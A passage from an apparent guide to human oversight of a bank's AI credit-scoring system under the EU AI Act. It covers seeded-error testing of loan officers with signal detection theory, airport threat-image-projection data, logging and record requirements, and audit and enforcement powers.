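AESIA allows the function only in test environments, which should have the same kind of data and cases as real work, because a planted error in the live system could lead to a real one. If the official missed it, a family would receive the wrong amount. The restriction makes sense for a system in which the official's approval triggers the payment without any further check. But officials in a test environment know that they are being tested and that no applicant will suffer from a mistake. They will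 probably read more carefully than usual, so the result will be closer to their best performance than to their typical one.

The guide gives no number of errors and no pass mark. It also does not mention measuring how often people reject correct outputs.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose the officers reject 42 of the 60 wrong recommendations, a *hit rate* of 70%, and 24 of the 240 correct ones, a *false-alarm rate* of 10%. The bank needs both figures. *Reliable Measurements of Threat Detection* (2003) makes the same point about airport baggage screeners.

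*Signal detection theory* separates the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones and the readiness to object. It assumes that each file leaves an officer with some degree of suspicion, which is higher on average when the recommendation is wrong but varies from file to file. The officer overrides when the suspicion passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, or d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong and for correct recommendations, in standard deviations:

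d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The position is 0.52 for 70% and −1.28 for 10%, so the officers' d′ is about 1.8. Someone who overrides at random has a d′ of zero.

Officers with the same d′ can get very different results, depending on their threshold. The table applies three thresholds to 10,000 applications, assuming the system is wrong on 5% of them.

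| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught, out of 500 | Correct outputs overridden, out of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 2% | 200 | 190 |
| As in the test | 70% | 10% | 350 | 950 |
| Low | 90% | 30% | 450 | 2,850 |

A manager can therefore raise the hit rate by telling officers to be more suspicious, but they will also overturn many more good recommendations. To improve both figures at once, the bank has to raise d′, for instance by showing officers the payslip next to the income the system used.

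The design of an AI tool can also unintentionally change people's threshold, meaning how much evidence they want before they decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement rates do not reveal this change. In its comparison, people kept roughly the threshold they had without AI when the tool helped them examine hypotheses instead of recommending an answer.

If an officer catches all ten seeded errors, the z-score of the hit rate is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, which gives 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The false alarms need the same correction.

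Sixty seeded errors give only a rough estimate of the team's hit rate, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%. For a single officer who catches seven out of ten errors, the interval is about 40% to 89%, so the bank can use this test to judge the team but not to rank its members. With 240 seeded errors and the same hit rate, the team's interval would narrow to about 64% to 75%. A larger test would not correct the bias that arises if seeded errors are easier to find than real ones.

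### Why the override rate proves little

An override rate is easier to obtain than a hit rate because nobody has to seed any errors. In the 10,000 applications above, the officers catch 350 of the 500 errors and override 950 correct outputs, so they override 1,300 applications, or 13%. A team that overrode 13% of applications at random would catch only about 65 of the errors, but a manager who saw only the override rate could not tell that team from this one.

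A low override rate is just as ambiguous. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If the system was wrong in 5% of cases, the officers could have caught every error by overriding it in exactly those cases, but they would have caught only one error in 20 on average if they overrode it at random.

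*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such rates with reviews of individual cases. At the bank, these reviews would quickly identify the team that overrides at random, because only five in 100 of its overrides would have corrected a real error, compared with about 27 in 100 for the other team. Missed errors would be harder to find, because there are only 150 among 8,700 approvals, or fewer than 2%. Finding enough of them to estimate a hit rate would take weeks of rereading, which is the main practical reason for seeding errors.

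### Setting a pass mark

Since Article 14 sets no hit rate, the bank has to derive one from the harm it will accept. If the system makes 30 wrong recommendations a day, officers with a hit rate of 70% let nine through. If the bank will accept no more than five, the officers need to catch 25 of the 30, or 83%, and this team fails. The bank could retrain the officers or give them more time. It could also ask the software company to halve the system's error rate, after which the same officers would let through four or five a day.

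A single overall pass mark can hide a serious weakness. The 42 errors caught might consist of 19 of the 20 missing zeros, 18 of the 20 second jobs and only five of the 20 debts that belong to someone else. The team would then do little to protect applicants with common names, despite its respectable average. The bank should set a pass mark for each type of error and decide beforehand whether the estimate or the lower end of its interval has to reach it. If the bank required the lower end to reach 60%, 42 out of 60 would not be enough.

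False alarms need a limit as well. In the example, the officers correct 350 outputs but wrongly overturn 950 correct ones, so the number of wrong results rises from 500 to 1,100. Their review is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least 2.7 times as much harm as wrongly overturning a correct recommendation.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold:

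β* = [P(correct) / P(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

P(correct) and P(error) are the shares of correct and wrong outputs. V_CR is the value of leaving a correct output alone, and C_FA is the loss from overriding one (a false alarm). V_H is the value of overriding a wrong output (a hit), and C_M is the loss from leaving one alone (a miss). An officer should override when the evidence in the file is at least β* times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is correct. If 5% of outputs are wrong and V_CR + C_FA equals V_H + C_M, β* is 95/5, or 19. At that threshold, a hunch would not justify an override, but a payslip that plainly contradicts the income figure the system used would.

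If suspicion varies equally for wrong and correct outputs, the officers in the example override at a ratio of about 2. That ratio would be right for a bank that values catching an error nearly ten times as much as leaving a correct output alone. Before the test, the bank should tell the officers which errors matter most, because otherwise each officer will use their own estimate.

### Seeding errors in live work

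In the test, one recommendation in five was wrong, whereas in the officers' daily work it is one in 20 or fewer. Research on visual search has repeatedly found that people are worse at detecting rare targets, so the 70% hit rate may overstate how many errors the officers catch in practice. A test with 60 errors at the realistic rate of 5% would need 1,200 files and 80 hours of the officers' time.

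Seeding errors among the day's real applications avoids this expense. The EDPS, unlike AESIA, recommends simulating anomalies during ordinary work, and gives airport screening as an example. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, or shows a complete X-ray image of a bag that contains one. Screeners press a button when they suspect a forbidden item.

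The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which is still in force, sets the EU rules for this practice. Under the consolidated text (European Commission, 2023), the system must not give the screener any hint that a fake image is coming. Afterwards the screener gets a message saying whether there was one, even if they missed it. Each screener logs in with a unique identifier, only authorised people can manage the system, and the system must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months. If it uses complete images of bags, a screener should not see the same one again within 12 months. A national authority checks that the images are realistic and up to date.

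Missing a fake bomb does no harm, because the bomb is only an image and is not in the bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that screeners at one European airport who spotted a fake item had to examine the same bag again without it. The fake image therefore could not distract them from a real weapon in that bag.

A bank could seed errors by inventing applicants or by changing the recommendations for real ones. Invented applicants are safer, as long as their files never reach the credit register, the payment software or the refusal statistics. Changed recommendations are more realistic, but if the software loses track of one, a real person may receive a refusal that the bank wrote as a test. To prevent this, the bank would need a block, separate from the officer's screen, that holds the letter until the officer has seen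 the true recommendation and decided again. Someone should also check daily that every seeded error is accounted for. If the software company cannot build such a block, the bank should keep to AESIA's restriction.

#### What airport data show

Buser and colleagues analysed how well 728 screeners spotted about 1.2 million fake images over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real forbidden items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake images had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fake ones. Seeded errors can therefore show who needs help and whether a team is improving, but officers who catch 90% of them may catch a smaller share of real errors.

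A reliable score for an individual takes a long time to collect. *Reliability* is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. On average, a screener had to see 125 fake images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person. The airport put fake items into 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the bank would seed about 17 applications a day, or about three per officer, and would need 74 working days to reach the 214 per officer for a reliability of 0.8. This is a rough guide, because the number needed depends on how much officers differ from one another.

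The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 also rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, as nearly everyone's hit rate approached the maximum. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images. The remedy is to replace the easiest images. If every seeded error at the bank is a missing zero, officers will soon check for little else.

Live seeding is poor at measuring false alarms. At the airport, many of the bags that screeners rejected when no fake image had been added did break a rule, such as the limit on liquids. A loan officer who overrides an ordinary recommendation may also be right, so the bank would have to reread a sample of those overrides to find the mistaken ones. In a test environment, it already knows the correct answer for every file. It makes sense to use a test environment before launch and after large changes, and live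 seeding in between to see how officers perform when they are tired and the queue is long.

#### How officers adapt to the test

Officers may learn to recognise the test instead of the error. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, a 2022 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate 600 fake images. The screeners judged about a third to be unrealistic, because the images had visible flaws or because they thought no terrorist would hide a weapon so poorly.

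The feedback can also mislead. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns there was no fake image may wrongly conclude the bag is safe. At the bank, an officer who questions a refusal and reads "no seeded error in this file" could conclude that the refusal is correct. The message should state that the file still needs a decision.

Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. If the bank did this based only on how many seeded errors officers caught, they would have a reason to override anything that looked slightly odd, which would harm real applicants. Before it starts seeding errors, the bank should record how often officers override ordinary recommendations, and check whether that rate jumps once seeding begins.

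Airports also continue to run covert tests because fake images test only the X-ray station. The bank could similarly have a colleague apply for a loan through the website with a forged payslip. This would test every step from the upload to the final letter, including whether officers act on a suspicion. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information among its options for checking that human review is meaningful.

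### When there is no agreed right answer

An applicant's income is a matter of fact, but experienced officers may disagree about whether a gap in employment justifies a refusal. The bank could ask three of them to assess such applications independently, without the system's recommendation, and test the team only on the cases where all three agree. This gives the test a defensible answer key but removes the hardest cases, so the team's score will be too high for the work as a whole. For cases on which the three disagree, the bank can only judge whether the officer being tested considered the right facts and gave a sensible reason. The EDPS asks organisations to give operators criteria for a good decision where no objective answer exists.

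Fairness is even harder to test because its definitions conflict, and Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy all of them at once. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is currently the only workable way to prove automation bias. For factual errors, a seeded test would give such an expert much stronger evidence.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Unfairness between groups often does not appear in any single file, so the bank has to test its analyst separately, with weekly figures instead of individual applications. Some sets would contain a seeded pattern, such as refusals for 28% of applicants under 25 and 20% of comparable older applicants. Others would contain only chance differences, to measure false alarms.

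The sets must be large enough to distinguish the pattern from chance. With 100 applicants in each age group, chance would produce a gap of eight percentage points or more nearly one time in five. With 500 in each, it would do so about three times in a thousand. An analyst who misses the pattern in the small set is not at fault. If the bank's real weekly figures are that small, the analyst should look at several months together. The bank should also seed more than one kind of unfairness, since an analyst who compares only refusal rates will miss a system that approves young applicants as often as others but lends them less.

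### When to repeat the test

A result applies to a particular system, screen, workload and group of officers. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to test again, and whether an update or a change of staff should trigger it. For the bank, these triggers would be reasonable:

| Change | What the bank tests |
|---|---|
| New model version or new data | The whole team, with new cases based on the errors the new version makes |
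| New screen | The old and new screens, with similar files |
| Higher caseload or different routing rules | The whole team, at the new time per application |
| New officers | The newcomers before they work alone, and the whole team if two or more of the six are new |
| An unexpected error reaches an applicant | Seeded errors of that type |
| No change for a year | The whole team, because habits change |

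After a model update, the bank should first find out how the system now fails. The new version may read every income correctly but start to confuse people with the same name. Officers could pass the old test and still miss most of the new errors.

A retest of the same size can miss a real decline. If the officers catch 36 of 60 seeded errors after the update instead of 42, the drop from 70% to 60% could easily be due to chance. Live seeding helps because 17 seeded errors a day add up to 340 in 20 working days. With 340 seeded errors before the update and 340 after, chance would rarely produce a ten-point difference.

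## Recording what the system did and what the overseer did

Tests show how well officers handle files whose correct outcome the bank already knows, but not what happened when an officer confirmed one applicant's refusal on 14 March. If that applicant complains in October, the officer will have reviewed thousands of other applications since, and the bank will have to rely on what it recorded on 14 March.

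### What the logs must contain

Article 12 of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of keeping *logs*, which are automatically generated records of events, throughout their lifetime. The software company, as designer, must meet this requirement. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose, so the company must work out how much detail a credit-scoring system needs.

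Article 12 requires logs that help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use. A new model version would be relevant to the first of these purposes, and a sudden jump in refusals to all three. Human oversight under Article 14 is not one of the listed purposes. A provider may well log overrides, since a cluster of them can point to a fault, but Article 12 does not mention overrides or approvals for a system like the bank's.

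Article 12 sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification. Logs of those systems must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last item follows from the two-person rule in Article 14(5), because without names nobody could check that two different people had confirmed a match. There is no equivalent list for credit scoring, so a log that records "refusal confirmed" without identifying who confirmed it could satisfy Article 12. The 2026 amendments left this unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act.

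Even under the biometric rule, a log could name both verifiers without showing whether the second one looked at the faces or only at the first one's answer.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

The provider (under Article 19) and the deployer (under Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

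Who controls the logs depends on where the software runs. If the software company hosts the system, it has most of the technical logs, and the bank may have only what its own loan software records. The model supplier may hold other logs. Neither article binds it in that role, so the software company needs a contract that gives it access to those logs. The bank can learn some of this before it buys, because Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

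Six months is short for a lending dispute. If the bank refused an applicant on 14 March and the applicant complained on 6 October, a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted them three weeks earlier. The Act requires the provider to keep design documents for much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market. An authority could therefore look up how the designers meant officers to override the system long after the logs of actual overrides had been deleted.

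Under a separate rule, financial institutions such as the bank must keep the logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires. The rule sets no retention period, so the logs presumably must be kept as long as the other documents. The bank would be prudent to keep them as long as the loan file, and for at least six months. The software company is not a financial institution and could delete the logs it holds after six months unless the contract forbids it.

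### What the draft standards add

Two unfinished standards are meant to fill in the details. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical specification, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and links it to the Act's requirements. The European draft only went out for comment in May, while the international standard had reached its final draft by June. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a German version of that final draft. By early December neither standard appears to have been published.

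CEN defines traceability in the European draft as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition covers only the system, so the bank's logs could prove that the right version assessed the right kind of application without showing that any officer saw the result. The draft does have a clause on "natural persons involved in review", but only in the part on remote biometric identification, so it keeps the Act's distinction between those systems and other high-risk systems.

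Two other parts of the draft would help the bank. The draft's definition of an "event" includes an expected change that does not occur, so if the software asks an officer to approve a refusal and nobody responds, the system can log the lack of response. Where a possible harm is irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to plan for logs to last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. A bank can reverse a refusal, but not always its consequences, for instance if the applicant needed the money by a certain date.

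The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers people's actions more fully. It gives a "user override event" as an example of a log entry and allows handwritten notes as entries. Where applicable, the technical documentation must specify any interaction with human controllers. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the later clauses and lists human oversight as one of three occasions for logging, along with normal operation and automated monitoring.

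But according to VDE's summary, the information these logs must contain is mostly about errors: codes, severity, failed operations, escalation and recovery. The logs must also include timestamps, component identifiers and, "where privacy permits", user identities. The refusal of 14 March produced no error code. The system misread an income, calculated a low score from it and recommended refusal, without any technical fault, and an officer agreed. A provider could record everything on this list and still have very little information about the decision the applicant is complaining about.

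### When a record can answer a legal question

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a criterion for what a record needs in order to answer yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether confidential data left an organisation or whether someone's authority was valid when they used it. The record must label events in the categories the law uses and include the relation on which the answer depends. The criterion does not apply to fairness or robustness, which depend on many decisions at once.

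Suppose the bank's log records "status 7" both when an officer confirms a refusal and when the software closes an application because nobody responded. This is a labelling failure, because a reader cannot tell whether a person was involved. A relation is missing if the bank has one list of officers' powers and another of refusals, but no record connecting each refusal to the officer who could have stopped it.

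Janssen's definition can be written compactly. A record E answers a question D if there is a procedure f such that f(E) gives the true answer in every case the question covers. To prove that a type of record fails, it is enough to find two cases with

E₁ = E₂ but D₁ ≠ D₂

Any procedure has to give the same answer to two identical records, so it must be wrong about one of them.

#### "Was a human able to intervene?"

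One of Janssen's four worked questions is whether a human was able to intervene. A bare log contains what happened, when, and whether the system's rules allowed it, for example "11:00:00, refusal letter sent, permitted". At least three different mornings could have produced that line:

- An experienced officer had the file open from 10:38 and could have granted the loan.
- The only person on duty was a trainee, who could comment on a recommendation but not reverse it.
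- An authorised officer was at the desk, but the recommendation appeared on the screen three seconds before the letter left.

The answer is yes on the first morning and no on the other two. The time of execution therefore cannot settle the question, however precise it is. The record also needs the overseer's authority at that moment and the intervention window, from which a reader can check whether

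t(effect) − t(visible) ≥ t(needed)

while somebody with the power to override was there to use it. If the recommendation appeared at 10:38:12 and the letter left at 11:00:00, the window was 21 minutes and 48 seconds. An officer needs about four minutes, so the answer is yes.

The third quantity in this check is a matter of judgment, because Janssen requires the window to be "usable" but sets no length. Two auditors would agree that 22 minutes is usable and three seconds is not. With a window of three minutes, they could disagree over the same record because one thinks a refusal deserves more time than the other does. For such cases, the bank's own measurements of how long officers need would be more useful than finer timestamps.

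#### How much the criterion establishes

Janssen stresses that the criterion is necessary but not sufficient. A record can have the right labels and relations and still be incomplete, wrong or dishonest. Janssen's legal argument is that a bare log may satisfy Article 12 and still be useless as evidence that effective oversight under Article 14 was possible. Janssen doesn't claim that the Act prescribes any particular format. In an appendix grading the claims in Janssen's report, Janssen marks the legal argument as defensible but contestable.

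The argument is sound but close to a truism, since a log assumed to contain only actions, times and permissions obviously can't be used to answer questions about anything else. Janssen concedes that the criterion would be trivial if organisations' records already contained the labels and relations. The criterion is useful in practice because the bank can take each question it expects from an auditor and check whether two mornings that went differently would leave the same record. If they would, more logging of the same kind will not help. For example, CEN's draft lists changes in processor use among possible events, but a year of such entries would not show who could have stopped a letter.

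Janssen has planned an experiment, but recruitment was still pending in July 2026 and there were no results. Three panels of practitioners in auditing, data protection and similar fields would answer the same questions about the same cases. The first panel would get only a log, the second the log and a map of which events led to which, and the third a record with relations and legal labels. Participants could answer yes, no or "cannot determine". Janssen would regard the criterion as false or trivial if the first panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on a relation.

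The last panel should score better because its members have more information. The more interesting result would be how often people with a bare log admit that they cannot tell and how often they guess, because auditors may do the same.

### One refusal, recorded twice

In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a discussion forum hosted by the European Commission, Phiri (2026) asks what a hospital could prove six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation. Phiri thinks many organisations could show that an override took place, but far fewer could show what the clinician saw, which model version was running or whether intervention was possible. The post gives no figures to support this, and Phiri has since promoted a framework for such records. The questions are still good, and the bank can apply them to the refusal of 14 March.

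A bare log of that refusal might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:37:52 | Application 2051, output: refuse |
| 10:42:05 | Application 2051, status: refused |
| 11:00:00 | Application 2051, letter: sent |

An adequate record of the same refusal contains much more:

| Item | Entry for application 2051 |
|---|---|
| Output | Recommendation to refuse; score of 31 against a pass mark of 50; monthly income read as €240 |
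| Versions | Assessment system 4.2; model version requested and model version that ran, both dated 3 March |
| Screen | Recommendation, score and the €240, beside a payslip that states €2,400; bank statement on a second tab, not opened |
| Opened | 10:38:12, by officer 4 |
| Decision | 10:42:05, officer 4 confirms the refusal |
| Authority | Officer 4, an assigned overseer since 1 February, may grant loans of up to €20,000 alone; this application is for €6,000 |
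| Means of intervening | Override button active; software holds the letter until 11:00 |
| Reason | "Income too low for the instalments" |
| Final outcome | Letter sent at 11:00; complaint on 6 October; loan granted on 9 October |

The bare log shows only that the system recommended refusal and that the application was refused. The person handling the complaint cannot tell from it whether an officer was involved. The fuller record shows that the system misread the income, that the payslip with the right figure was on the screen, and that an officer with enough time and authority confirmed the refusal anyway.

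The difference affects what the bank should fix. If the payslip had been on the unopened tab, the bank should change the screen. If officer 4 had lacked the authority to grant €6,000, it should change the rota or the rules. Here the screen and the rules were in order, so the bank should find out how often officers miss such errors, for example by planting more of them in its next test.

Several entries are easy to get wrong. The record lists both the model version the software requested and the version that ran, because the two can differ. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) provides separate fields for them in a record format for AI agents that write software. The authority entry must describe officer 4's powers on 14 March, since the October staff list would be wrong if the officer had changed teams in the summer. The final outcome must include what the applicant received,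 because a manager or another program may change the officer's decision.

The screen entry is the hardest to supply afterwards. The bank can rebuild the screen later if it keeps every version of the layout, the values displayed and the documents in the file, but it cannot work out which tab the officer opened or whether the override button was working that morning. In the forum discussion, Priem slightly overstates the problem by arguing that what a person saw, and whether they could still intervene, are lost unless the organisation captures them at the moment of the decision.

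The bank should keep the same entries when officers agree with the system as when they override it. If it documents only overrides, it will have a full record of the cases in which an officer noticed a problem, but almost nothing on cases like application 2051, in which the officer agreed with the system.

### What the fuller record leaves open

The record does not show whether officer 4 thought about the application. The file was open for 3 minutes and 53 seconds, almost exactly the time the bank allows. The officer may have studied the payslip and misread it, or looked at the score and left the desk. If the file had been open for only five seconds, we would know that the officer had not read the documents, but no length of time can prove that an officer did read them.

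The authority entry has a similar weakness. It shows that officer 4 was allowed to grant the loan, but the officer may have expected the manager to reverse any such decision. This might be visible only across many records, and only if each includes the final outcome. If managers reversed 38 of the last 40 overrides, the officers had little authority in practice.

A record does not prove that its contents are true. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose that organisations sign their records digitally. They acknowledge that a valid signature shows who produced a record, but not that it is complete or true. Protecting a record against later changes does not correct an entry that was false from the start.

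In their sample record, the person accountable for a software change and the human who reviewed it have the same email address. Anyone who checked that a reviewer was listed, without reading the entries, would conclude that the change had passed human review. The format also makes the reviewer optional, so an empty field could mean that nobody reviewed the work or that nobody recorded the review. The bank's software should therefore enter "none" when no officer has looked at an application.

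### What recording costs

Storing records of 600 loan applications a day is a minor expense. If the bank saves five one-megabyte screenshots per application, it needs 3 gigabytes a day, or 750 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days. If it instead saves 20 kilobytes of text per application, with references to the layout and the documents, it needs 3 gigabytes a year. Agents produce more data, because each of their actions needs an entry. ISO/IEC warns in its draft that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down, so the organisation has to consider whether each kind of entry is worth having for oversight.

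Screenshots take up space, but a worse problem is that each one is another copy of an applicant's payslip, which the bank has to protect, find when the applicant asks for their data, and delete on time. References avoid most of this, provided the bank occasionally tests that it can still rebuild an old screen.

Under the Act, EU data-protection law still applies to all personal data in the logs, so the bank needs a specific purpose for holding the data and may keep them no longer than that purpose requires. The bank could therefore set different retention periods. It would keep the output, versions, authority, decision, reason and outcome with the loan file, and after six months, the minimum for automatic logs, delete details such as which tabs the officer opened. If an applicant complained in October, the bank would then no longer know whether the officer had opened the bank statement in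 March. It should at least suspend deletion for any application already in dispute.

#### Watching the overseers

The same record also shows in detail how each officer works. At 100 applications a day, it holds more than 20,000 timed decisions per officer each year. A manager could use them to rank the team by speed, which would put officers under the same pressure as a daily target. It would also make the record unreliable as evidence, because officers who know that their manager checks how long files stay open will learn to leave each one open for four minutes.

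Article 12 requires the identity of human verifiers only for remote biometric identification, so the bank needs another justification for recording data about its loan officers. Article 26 gives it a good argument, since the bank can hardly show that a competent and authorised person made a decision if it doesn't know who made it. That argument covers recording the officer's identity and authority, and the times when the officer opened and decided the case. It is much weaker for keystrokes, webcam images or eye tracking, which would intrude far more and still not show what the officer was thinking.

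National law may set tighter limits. The Act lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better, and it lets collective agreements do the same. The bank must notify its staff before it introduces the system, and that would be a sensible time to agree on who may see the records.

An agreement could limit line managers to totals for the whole team and open individual records to the people who handle complaints, audits and tests. The records could use labels such as "officer 4", with the list of names held outside the lending department. In a team of six, colleagues could still easily identify the officer because they know who was working on the morning of 14 March. Restricting access and logging who uses it will protect the officers better than replacing names with numbers.

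#### Reasons that fit every file

At one minute each, writing reasons for the 150 daily refusals takes 2.5 of the five hours a day that the six officers have to spare. Writing reasons for all 600 applications would take ten hours, twice what they have.

Officers who write 25 reasons a day will start to reuse stock phrases. "Income too low for the instalments" is true of many refusals, and it also fitted application 2051, where the income had been misread. A menu of standard reasons is faster and makes the reasons easy to count, but it also lets the officer choose one without opening the documents. In free text, an officer may write that an applicant seemed ill or is pregnant, which the bank should not store. Applicants also generally have a right to see the data an organisation holds about them, so a cautious officer may choose wording that will not embarrass anyone.

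In the forum discussion, Shiraki observes that a reason which only repeats the conclusion is a label, and suggests that the record state what the decision was about, what the person was trying to protect, what they were permitted to do and why they decided as they did. This might suit a clinician with one difficult case. A loan officer with 25 refusals a day would soon use a stock phrase for each of the four parts, though the bank could require the full structure only for overrides and disputed cases.

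For ordinary refusals, having officers type in the payslip income before they see the system's figure would help them catch a missing zero and would produce better evidence than a written reason. If an officer had typed 240 for application 2051, a reviewer could have found the mistake by opening the payslip.

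## Auditing human oversight

Nobody outside the software company has to check the loan system before the bank buys it. Under Article 43 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 43*), providers of most Annex III systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, carry out the *conformity assessment* themselves. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the system meets requirements such as Article 14, and checks its development process and its arrangements for monitoring the system after sale.

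### Who checks, and when

In some cases an outside body, called a *notified body*, takes part in the assessment. The provider of a biometric system may assess the system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. While neither exists, the provider must use a notified body. That body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then monitors the quality management system afterwards, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. For products under Annex I, such as medical devices, the assessment follows the law for that product and includes the AI Act's requirements.

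The Commission can extend outside checks to the other Annex III systems. In doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

At this stage, a provider or notified body can confirm that the override button works and that the screen shows the payslip, but it cannot observe the bank's officers, because the bank may not have chosen them yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, also lets a provider test a system in real conditions with a future deployer before selling it, so the software company could run a trial with the bank's own officers. Such a trial is voluntary, and even a good result would not show whether the officers still read the payslips a year later, after the bank had cut the team from six to four.

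Once the bank uses the system, a market surveillance authority can examine both the system and its use. For the bank's loan system, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. The supervisor covers only AI directly connected with financial services, so a different authority would probably examine the bank's recruitment software.

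The bank can also have its internal audit department or an outside firm check the oversight. The Act does not require this, but it is the only one of these checks that the bank can schedule itself, and it can happen before any applicant complains.

### Inspection powers and fines

Providers must give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, where this is relevant to the authorities' work. An authority can get access to the source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has found that testing and the provider's documents were not enough. The code would be of little help with most questions about oversight, because it does not show, for example, whether an officer opened a payslip.

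These access rules name only providers. But Article 74 also applies the EU's general law on product inspections to everyone the AI Act covers, including deployers. Under that law, authorities can demand documents and inspect without notice, so the supervisor can ask the bank for its test results and visit the loan desk. An equality body investigating discrimination can get the same documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or the bank if necessary.

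The Omnibus gives the AI Office more detailed powers over systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model. The AI Office's officials can enter business premises, copy records, and question staff and record their answers. The Office can also order a company to preserve data, appoint outside auditors, and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. The power to question staff is especially useful for auditing oversight, because officers may describe pressures that do not appear in any document. However, these powers cover a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group, so they would not extend to the bank in the example.

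Providers and deployers that breach their main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. If the bank has a turnover of €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million for assigning officers without authority. If the software company is a small firm with a turnover of €10 million, it could be fined up to €300,000 for a design that makes oversight impossible. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the limit chosen in the same way. Since the Omnibus, failing to have the required written agreement between the provider and its model supplier can also lead to a fine.

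When setting a fine, authorities consider whether the company acted negligently, what measures it had in place, and whether it reported the problem itself. A bank that tests its officers, finds that they miss most misread incomes, and fixes the screen therefore has a better defence than one that never tested them. The test also creates a written record of the weakness, which would count heavily against a bank that did not fix it.

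Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, but the oversight duties for the bank's loan system don't start until December 2027. Until then, the supervisor has inspection powers under the Act but cannot enforce Article 14 or 26 against the system.

### What the provider's file contains

The technical documentation is the main thing an authority or notified body reads. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its contents, and several items concern oversight:

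| Item in Annex IV | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Description of the user interface, and the instructions for use | Whether the officers have the screen and the instructions that the provider assessed |
| Assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14 | Whether the provider gave reasons for its choices, and which risks it left to the bank |
| Capabilities, limits and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Whether the warnings that reached the officers match what the provider knew |
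| Test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible | Whether anyone tested the system with human overseers, and on which version |
| Changes over the system's lifetime | Whether the provider looked at oversight again after a new model version |
| Plan for monitoring the system after sale | Whether the provider collects overrides and missed errors from its customers |

The documentation must include the metrics the provider used to measure compliance with the Act's requirements, which include human oversight under Article 14. An auditor can reasonably ask which metric the provider used for oversight. Annex IV does not prescribe one, so the provider may have described oversight without measuring it.

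An auditor the bank hires has no legal right to this file, so the bank should secure access to it, or at least to the parts about oversight, in its contract with the software company. Small and mid-sized providers may supply the information in a simplified form, which could leave the auditor with less detail.

### An audit from claim to stop button

The auditor begins by writing down a claim that evidence could disprove, such as "From January to June, an officer with the power to grant the loan opened every file with a recommended refusal before the refusal letter went out." A single letter sent before such an officer opened the file would disprove it. "The bank has effective human oversight" is too vague to test this way. The auditor might also test the claim that officers catch at least 83% of misread incomes, which requires different evidence.

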